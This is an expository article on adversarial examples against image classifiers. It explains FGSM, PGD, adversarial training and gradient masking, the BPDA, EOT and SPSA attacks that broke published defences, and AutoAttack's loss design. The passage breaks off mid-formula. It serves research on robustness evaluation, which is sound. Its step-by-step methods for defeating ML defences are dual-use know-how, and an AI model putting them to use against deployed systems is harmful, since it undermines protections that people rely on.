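# Testing defended AI models against unknown and high-intensity attacks

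## Attacks, defences and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, usually in a way that would not fool a person. Researchers had shown such inputs for spam filters by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found a good way to produce them for neural networks, according to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute. A large literature has followed on defended models, which are trained, modified or fitted with filters to resist adversarial examples. Measuring whether a defence works is itself a hard problem.

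The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered the image's pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The altered image looks identical to the original, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

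Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε = 0.007, an average weight of 0.01 and 100,000 inputs, the output shifts by 7, although each input moves by only 0.007. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same attack to work on them.

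### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states the goal, knowledge and powers of the attacker the defence should withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and look at outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works.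 A defence may still rely on a secret, like a cipher's key, if the owner can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the model.

As for powers, most work on images caps the size of the change. The cap is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it needs a measure of size. If δ₁, δ₂, … δₙ are the amounts that the attacker adds to the n numbers in an image, the two usual measures are:

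L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, … |δₙ|

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every number in the image, but none of them by more than ε. An L2 budget caps the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, and the attacker can spend it all in one place. (Two other norms will come up now and then: L1 adds up the absolute changes, and L0 counts how many numbers changed.)

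Robustness within an L-infinity budget leaves much unknown about robustness within an L2 budget, and vice versa. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of colour pictures 32 pixels square, so each picture is 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses reference budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for this collection. An attacker who changes every number by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget, but the total change has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L-infinity budget.

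All such budgets rest on the assumption that a small change does not alter the true label. This assumption is reasonable for photographs but irrelevant for malware, where the attacker can make the altered program look as different as they like as long as it still does its damage.

### How attacks search

Within the budget, the attacker has to find a change that works. Gradient-based attacks do this with calculus. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper:

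x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model does worse on the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε and adding the result to x changes every number by the full L-infinity budget in the direction that raises the loss.

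For a linear classifier, this single step is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, though, the gradient is only reliable close to x, so one large step can miss misclassified inputs within the allowed distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

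Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack commonly starts from a random point inside the budget. At each step it computes the gradient at the current point xₜ and moves every number by a small amount α. The projection Π then returns any number that is more than ε from its original value to that limit. After a set number of steps, the attacker checks whether the model now errs, and can restart from another random point if it does not. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That is enough steps to get from the original image to the edge of the budget, with 10 to spare.

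Both methods need the model's gradients. Gradient-free attacks do without the target's own, and they come in three families:

- Score-based attacks query the model for its confidence scores and work out a promising direction from how the scores respond to small trial changes.
- Decision-based attacks query for the final label alone, often by wandering along the boundary where the label flips.
- Transfer attacks build adversarial examples on a substitute model, whose gradients the attacker does have, and then try them on the target.

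The number of queries an attack needed used to be a serious constraint. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was not unusual for attacks to need more than 100,000, while NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

An attacker with access to a model's gradients has strictly more information than one without, so should do better. When a gradient-free attack does better instead, Carlini and colleagues take it as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead attacks although inputs that fool it still exist. Careful evaluations therefore include both kinds of attack. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), a study of classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, adds query-based attacks to test whether the classifiers' robustness to gradient-based attacks extends to attacks that don't use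 gradients. It also includes transfer attacks from conventionally trained copies, which an attacker who knew about the reinforcement learning would naturally try.

### Adversarial training

The most common way to build a defended model is to train it on attacked inputs, recomputed as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

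In the formula, S is the set of permitted changes, such as all changes within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The inner maximum is the attack, the permitted change that most increases the model's loss on one input. E averages that loss over inputs and their labels. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters that keep the average low. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current model, updates the parameters on the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeats this with the next batch.

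If the true worst-case loss on an input is small, no change in S will fool the model on that input, even if the change is found by an attack that nobody has invented yet.

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that the approximation is good. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. A weaker approximation can fail badly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way with large perturbation budgets overfit to FGSM's narrow range of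 examples and had no robustness against PGD.

The promised robustness also applies only to changes within S. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 stayed accurate for changes up to that size, but its accuracy fell sharply soon beyond it. For other kinds of change, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved a stronger result for a toy problem in which one input feature agrees with the label most of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A small L-infinity change cannot flip the strong feature, but an L1 change can if it is concentrated on that feature. The weak features together withstand the L1 attack, but a tiny L-infinity shift applied to all of them defeats a classifier that relies on them. Since a classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones, its error averaged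 over the two attacks can never fall below one half, the error of a model that always gives the same answer. On real images, from MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each one alone.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean inputs. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. NIST still counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proven resilient. The other two are formal verification and randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction over many noisy copies of an input.

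### Unknown attacks and stronger attacks

An attack can be unknown to the makers of a defence because it makes a new kind of change to the input. For example, a model trained against faint noise may be given a slightly rotated image.

An attack can also be unknown because it searches in a new way, even within a budget that the defence is claimed to cover. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST model on gradient-based attacks in L1, L2 and L-infinity. The model appeared to resist all of them, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports a similar weakness in MNIST models trained on mixtures of attacks. Those models resisted gradient-based attacks reasonably well, but decision-based attacks much less well. The paper's worst-case score therefore combines three gradient-based attacks with a gradient-free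 one.

An attack may also target a part of the system that its defenders did not consider. Carlini and colleagues mention flipping bits in the stored weights, causing errors in the data pipeline and planting a backdoor in the model, but they place all three outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. If a model is wrapped in filters, attackers can also target the filters.

A new search method that succeeds within the stated budget refutes a defence's robustness claim, but a new kind of change does not, because the claim did not cover it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5. An L-infinity attack that exceeds this L2 limit does not break the defence, however small the attack's L-infinity budget. They add that such a result is still useful because it shows that the defence may be of limited use in practice. That may be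 the main concern for someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

An attack's intensity is separate from its novelty and can mean several things, including the size of the change it makes to the input. Scionis and colleagues argue that a single value of ε, the limit on that size, is a poor basis for comparing models, because accuracy falls at different rates in different models as ε grows, and their accuracy curves can cross. When they varied the L2 budget in a comparison of 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking.

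Another is search effort with the size held fixed. Against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD with 40 steps and one start left 93.2% of images correctly classified. With 100 steps and 20 starts, it left 89.3%. Fifty times the computation lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, which suggests that more search of this kind would achieve little, though other kinds might achieve more. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes. They also point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a defence should not depend on the attacker giving up early.

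Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's skill and knowledge. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network in the same paper used the same budget and seven-step PGD algorithm but different information about the network. Its accuracy was 86.0% on adversarial examples built with an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% on examples built with a separately trained copy that had the same defence, and 50.0% on examples built with the network's own gradients. Skill is harder to quantify, but it shows in adaptive attacks, which someone designs after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. A static test instead reuses a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defence, and Carlini and colleagues consider such tests to be of very limited value.

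### Why a score is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Defenders want to know the share of inputs for which no permitted change causes an error. An attack that fools the model on an input proves that such a change exists. If the attack fails, it may have missed one, but the score still counts the input as robust. Robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the share defenders want to know.

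Let d*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on x. An attack that looks for small changes returns some d(x), which is always at least d*(x). The true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs with d*(x) > ε, and the measured robust accuracy is the share with d(x) > ε. Every input in the first group is also in the second, so the measured figure is at least as high as the true one, whatever the attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the argument in terms of loss and call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. On their account, a defence can improve its score by making successful attacks harder to find, even if the model is no more robust.

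Arithmetic alone can sometimes show that a reported robustness score is too high. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7, tested with FGSM only. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. The 70% score therefore reflects the weakness of the FGSM attack.

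For small networks, robust accuracy can sometimes be computed exactly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) framed the search for a permitted change that causes an error as an optimisation problem, which a solver can use to find such a change or prove that none exists. For one MNIST classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest, so its robust accuracy on those images is exactly 95.62%. Across the networks studied, the method also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack. Such proofs are often infeasible even for networks of modest size, as Carlini and colleagues note, and they cover only the particular inputs tested. For most defended models, only an upper bound on robust accuracy is known.

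The bound can at least be made tighter by running several attacks and scoring each input against all of them. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 100 inputs, all of which the model classifies correctly when left alone. Attack A leaves 60 correct and attack B leaves 65. Together they leave 45:

| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Both attacks fool the model | 20 |
| Only A fools it | 20 |
| Only B fools it | 15 |
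| Neither fools it | 45 |

A tester who reports the stronger attack's result records 60%. But a real attacker can try A and, if it fails, try B, so the model withstands both attacks on only 45 inputs. The tester can't calculate this joint figure from the separate scores of 60 and 65. It could be as high as 60, if A fools the model wherever B does, or as low as 25, if the two never succeed on the same input. The tester therefore has to keep each attack's result for each input.

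Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring. Let f(a, x) be 1 if the model is still correct on input x after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The figure to report is the average over x of the minimum over a of f(a, x), which here is 45%. Taking the average for each attack first and then the minimum gives 60%. They note that in practice the single worst attack often comes close to the per-input figure, so a gap this wide should not be taken as typical. The rule also applies when A and B make different kinds of change, such as noise and rotation. The 45% is then the model's accuracy against an attacker who can choose either one for each input.

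Many studies, particularly outside image classification, instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or targets on which the attacker reaches the stated goal. This rate is a lower bound rather than an upper bound, because a better attacker could succeed at least as often on the same targets.

Adding a third attack to the pool can lower the 45% but can never raise it, so the only drawback of including a weak attack is the extra computing. A pool of separate attacks can still miss the damage done by combining them. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for certain linear classifiers, mixing weaker noise with a smaller rotation does more damage than choosing either one at full strength. They saw the same effect in neural networks trained on real images.

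## Image defences broken after publication in 2018 and 2020

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and a 2018 re-test showed that it can be far above the true value. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's stated threat model. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

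| Defence | Images | Result in the original paper | Accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | authors' own attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | tested with a single gradient step | 0% |
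| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | attack success under 5% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

ImageNet is a large collection of full-size photographs. Attack budgets differ from row to row, so each re-test result applies only to the defence it tested. Thermometer encoding counts as completely broken even though it keeps 30% accuracy under attack, because adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%. The paper that introduced the detector presented it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

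### How gradients become useless

A network can learn to mask its gradients during training without anyone intending it. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence causes the masking, and they describe three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the defence has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 changes none of the digits, so the derivative is zero, but a digit flips as soon as the value passes 0.7. In the paper that introduced the defence, an attack designed for this encoding left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples made on a different model lowered it to 67%, which hinted that something was wrong.

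Randomness at test time makes a defence's gradients stochastic, so a gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. One ImageNet defence rescales each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels square, then places it at random within a blank 331-pixel square. Its developers attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which reduced accuracy to 33%. They dismissed an attack over the full range as computationally impossible.

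Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long loop in which each step uses the previous step's result. The derivative of the whole loop is the product of the derivatives of its steps. If each of 100 steps had a derivative of 0.9, the product would be about 0.00003, and with a derivative of 1.1 it would be nearly 14,000. PixelDefend contains a loop like this. Before classifying an image, it shifts the image towards the most probable one nearby, using a generative model to estimate how probable each image is. Its makers thought that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation they required ruled out an attack on the whole system.

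### BPDA and EOT

A program that computes gradients runs the network forwards to get the output, then backwards to get the derivatives. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) leaves the forward pass alone and swaps the troublesome step for a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. Suppose a defence cleans each image with a function g before passing it to a classifier f. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of g is roughly that of a function that does nothing. This gives:

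∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change x̂. This worked on PixelDefend and on JPEG compression, one of the input transformations. For thermometer encoding, the attacker computed gradients through a stand-in function that rises gradually where the real encoding jumps. Each gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. Using a stand-in on the forward pass too worked far less well or not at all, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

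For randomness, the remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation drawn from a set T, the attacker follows the gradient of the average output:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

At every step of EOT, the attacker draws n random transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. Ten draws were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network. EOT also reduced accuracy to 0% against random resizing and padding, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials. EOT combined with BPDA defeated a random, non-differentiable input transformation that rebuilds the image from patches of clean images.

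Defense-GAN was the one defence that the attackers only partly broke. It replaces each input with the closest image that a generator G can produce from some code z. The attackers searched over z instead of over pixels, so G could produce every candidate and the gradient had to pass through G only once. They found an adversarial example for every image, at about 1.5 times the distance from the original needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these examples unchanged and misclassify them. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest image, and this changed the examples enough that the attack failed. BPDA against the real version then succeeded 45% of the time. Some of the remaining 55% accuracy may therefore come from errors in the defence's search.

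### SPSA

BPDA requires someone to study the defence and find a good stand-in. Uesato and colleagues instead used a general method from 1992 that needs no gradients at all, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). The attacker draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, one for each number in the image, and measures the loss a small distance c along v in both directions. The estimate of the gradient is the average of many such probes:

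ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ · [L(x + c·vᵢ) − L(x − c·vᵢ)] / (2c)

This works because each probe's fraction is approximately g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …, where g₁, g₂, … are the true slopes for the individual numbers in the image and v₁, v₂, … are the probe's signs. Multiplying by v₁ turns the first term into g₁, because v₁² = 1, and leaves every other term with a random sign. Over many probes the other terms cancel, leaving g₁. The attacker then uses the estimate where PGD would use the exact gradient.

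Because c is not infinitely small, SPSA can detect a change in loss across a jump or a short flat stretch where the exact gradient is zero. This takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 random directions per step for up to 100 steps. With too little computation, a gradient-free attack may make even an undefended model look robust. In a preliminary test on an undefended ImageNet classifier, 256 directions per step left 29% of images correctly classified, while 8,192 left none.

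The SPSA attack reduced the accuracy of JPEG compression from 15% to 0%. PixelDefend had kept 75% accuracy against adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network. SPSA reduced this to 10%, though the test used only 100 images because attacking each one took so much computation.

Another defence was tested weakly even though its gradients were not masked. It placed a neural network in front of an ImageNet classifier to remove adversarial noise, and it had won a public competition against attackers who did not know which defence they faced. For their "white-box" test, its makers generated examples against the classifier without the denoiser and transferred them to the full system, which kept 75% accuracy. Both networks are differentiable, so PGD can be run through the two together. When Uesato and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to 0%.

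### Why the adversarially trained model survived

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has no discrete step, no randomness at test time and no long loop, so nothing in its design breaks the gradient. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. They had measured their claim with a strong iterative attack, so the re-test could lower the reported accuracy only a little. The claim was modest, since the attack still fooled the network on more than half of the images. Cascade adversarial training, which trains a network partly on examples generated from an earlier one, survived for the same reason, with a weaker claim. Its accuracy was 16% at a budget of 0.015, where the Mądry network keeps over 70%.

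Training could still have taught the network to mask its gradients. Uesato and colleagues checked for this with SPSA. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on a later adversarially trained model, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA, 61.1% under PGD, and similar losses for the two attacks. These results are good evidence that PGD missed little within the budget, although both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

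Networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets have no robustness against PGD and can show extreme masking. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained one on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 71% on clean images, 77% under an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255, and 88.5% when the attack's budget was 16/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### Thirteen later defences

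*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke or weakened every one. They reported on every defence they selected, so they did not get this result by leaving out failures. The developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results. The attacks used only known techniques, which suggests that the developers could have found the weaknesses themselves.

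Six of the thirteen defences show what the original tests missed. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 for the diverse ensemble and about 8/255 for the rest.

| Defence | Original test | Re-test | What the original test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Attacks that query the model directly without gradients |
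| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | Enough steps, and steps of a suitable size |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | A numerically unstable calculation that spoiled the gradients |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 44% | Averaging gradients during the attack, not finished attacks |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Averaging over the random choice of discarded pixels |
| Adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% | An objective that matched what the attacker needs |

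The diverse ensemble shows how much attack intensity alone can matter. The original evaluation used PGD with only ten small steps, plus two other attacks so similar to PGD that all three were likely to fail together. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%, but further steps had no effect. Making three attempts per image reduced accuracy to 7%. A different kind of attack then eliminated the remaining accuracy by starting from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moving along the decision boundary towards the original.

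Tramèr and colleagues at first expected their attack on the adversarially trained detectors to fail, because the defence's developers seemed to have done everything right. The system has an ordinary classifier and one detector per class, and it accepts a label only if the detector for that class agrees. To pass off a cat as a dog, an attacker must fool both the classifier and the dog detector. The developers' attack fooled the classifier, then raised whichever wrong-class detector had the highest score, so it could keep raising the truck detector's score while the classifier's answer was "dog". The problem was this objective, which could improve without bringing the attack any closer to success, and there was no sign of masked gradients. The new attack fixed the target class first and tried each wrong class in turn.

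A mismatched objective also made one detector look more robust than it was. The detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift. The original tests used EOT to handle the noise but kept PGD's usual goal of maximising the error, which produces images on which the classifier is abnormally confident. The detector caught 71% of these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead used EOT to search for small changes that gave an image the same class scores as a normal picture from another class, and the detector caught none of the resulting attacks.

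Several of these defences made adversarial training less effective. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. Thermometer encoding had the same effect in 2018. This is probably because a defence that weakens gradient attacks also weakens the attack used in training, so the network never learns from the worst examples.

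Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a new standard set of tests. For any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Surviving the attacks that broke earlier defences is therefore only a first check.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of result that a properly working attack should not produce. Any of them is a good reason to suspect masking, but it shows only that the attack is underperforming, which may have other causes.

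An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack. If it does worse, misleading gradients may have trapped it at a poor point, or its steps may have been too small or too few to reach the limit of the perturbation budget.

An attack with access to gradients should likewise do at least as well as one without it. Against thermometer encoding, the attack without gradients did better by 13 points. A smaller gap is weaker evidence of gradient masking, because the ranking of two attacks also depends on their settings. One network that Gomes trained against PGD at 16/255 kept 38% accuracy under PGD and 36% under SPSA, which has no access to gradients, and Gomes did not count it as masked.

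An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since it can turn any image grey. The paper on a speech recognition defence, one of the thirteen from 2020, reported an unlimited attack that sometimes failed. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version of essentially the same attack and it succeeded every time, which suggests a fault in the original code.

Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Against another of the thirteen defences, trying a few thousand random changes per image brought MNIST accuracy below 50%. This happened because the classifier's scores were so noisy that it misclassified even an unaltered image 5–10% of the time.

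Finally, a larger budget should make attacks more successful, because it includes every change that a smaller budget allows. The FGSM-trained network clearly departed from this pattern when it became more accurate as the budget grew. But success can also level off because the attack's steps are too short to use the larger budget.

A model can pass most of these checks and still be much weaker than it looks. In Gomes's comparison, a published defence called Feature Scatter kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD and 67% under SPSA, and unlimited PGD reduced it to 0%, as it should. But accuracy fell to 39% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Gomes calls the checks crude, partly because most of them give a yes-or-no result, while masking is a matter of degree.

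### Two studies from 2026

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks still tend to break new defences. It describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says the method scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other threat models. Two studies from 2026 look for an alternative without these drawbacks in other kinds of model or training.

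Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested an older kind of model that classifies an input by comparing it with every training example:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K measures the similarity between the input x and the training example xᵢ, and the αᵢ are learned weights. Without adversarial training, these models were up to 40 percentage points more accurate under attack than ordinarily trained neural networks on tasks with many classes, and up to 70 points more accurate on tasks with two. On some datasets, they were almost as accurate under attack as adversarially trained networks.

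Gradient masking is a concern here because common choices of K fall towards zero as x moves away from a training example, and where K is nearly flat the gradient is nearly zero. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a flatter loss might explain the gap, so they ran SPSA alongside gradient-based attacks to check for masking. This check is reasonable, but SPSA can detect a slope only if the loss differs between its two probes, and on a wide enough plateau it doesn't. Adversarial examples transferred from a neural network would be a useful further test because they don't depend on the kernel machine's gradients.

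*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* includes transfer tests of this kind. It trains a classifier by rewarding correct label guesses, with half of the guesses made at random. Under a 250-step PGD attack, a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 56% accuracy, against 5% for an ordinary one. The attack's L2 budget was 7, 14 times the usual reference value of 0.5, so accuracy this high should itself raise suspicion.

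The paper's measurements show why PGD struggles. On the ordinary network, the gradients at successive steps point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). On the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity falls as low as −0.2, so steps partly undo one another, and the gradients are about a sixth as large. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8%. Its advantage also nearly vanished under AutoAttack's first gradient attack (17% against 15%) and under a gradient-free attack (12% for both). The paper concludes that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, which is effectively gradient masking.

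The evidence is less clear for the paper's proposed defence, which combines reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combined model kept 36% accuracy under the same AutoAttack component, against 25% for conventional adversarial training, and 32% against 20% under the gradient-free attack, which suggests some real gain over a weak baseline. But it kept 49% under PGD with its own gradients and only 23% on examples transferred from the model with conventional adversarial training. The transfer attack was stronger even though it did not use the target's gradients, so the tests do not rule out gradient masking in this model either.

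The paper acknowledges that attacks designed specifically for reinforcement-trained models might reveal more weaknesses. One candidate is the method Tramèr and colleagues used to break k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose gradients were also erratic. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image.

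## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Designing an adaptive attack for each defence takes expert time, and the results are hard to compare because every defence faces a different attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a standard test that anyone can run without tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

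### PGD with automatic step sizes

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. In ordinary PGD the tester must choose it, and the best choice varies by model. With a fixed step size, the loss also tends to level off after a few steps, so running the attack longer may help little.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and halves it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far.

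Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of steps. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models when every attack maximised cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD.

### Output scaling and the DLR loss

Cross-entropy can itself cause PGD to fail. A classifier produces one output zᵢ for each class and converts the outputs to probabilities. If y is the correct class, the loss is:

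pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

CE(x, y) = −log p_y

Its gradient with respect to the image is:

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Multiplying all the outputs by a large constant produces this certainty. The largest output remains the largest, so the predictions do not change and the same adversarial examples still work.

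Suppose a three-class model gives an image the outputs 5, 3 and 1, and the class with output 5 is correct:

| Outputs multiplied by | Outputs | Probability of the second class | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.12 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 50, 30, 10 | 0.000000002 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 500, 300, 100 | 0 after rounding | −0.5 |

PGD with an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient is still usable. But at a factor of 100 the second probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the 32-bit numbers these programs typically use cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the gradient as exactly zero, which gives PGD no direction to move in.

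The last column is the loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the outputs before conversion to probabilities):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

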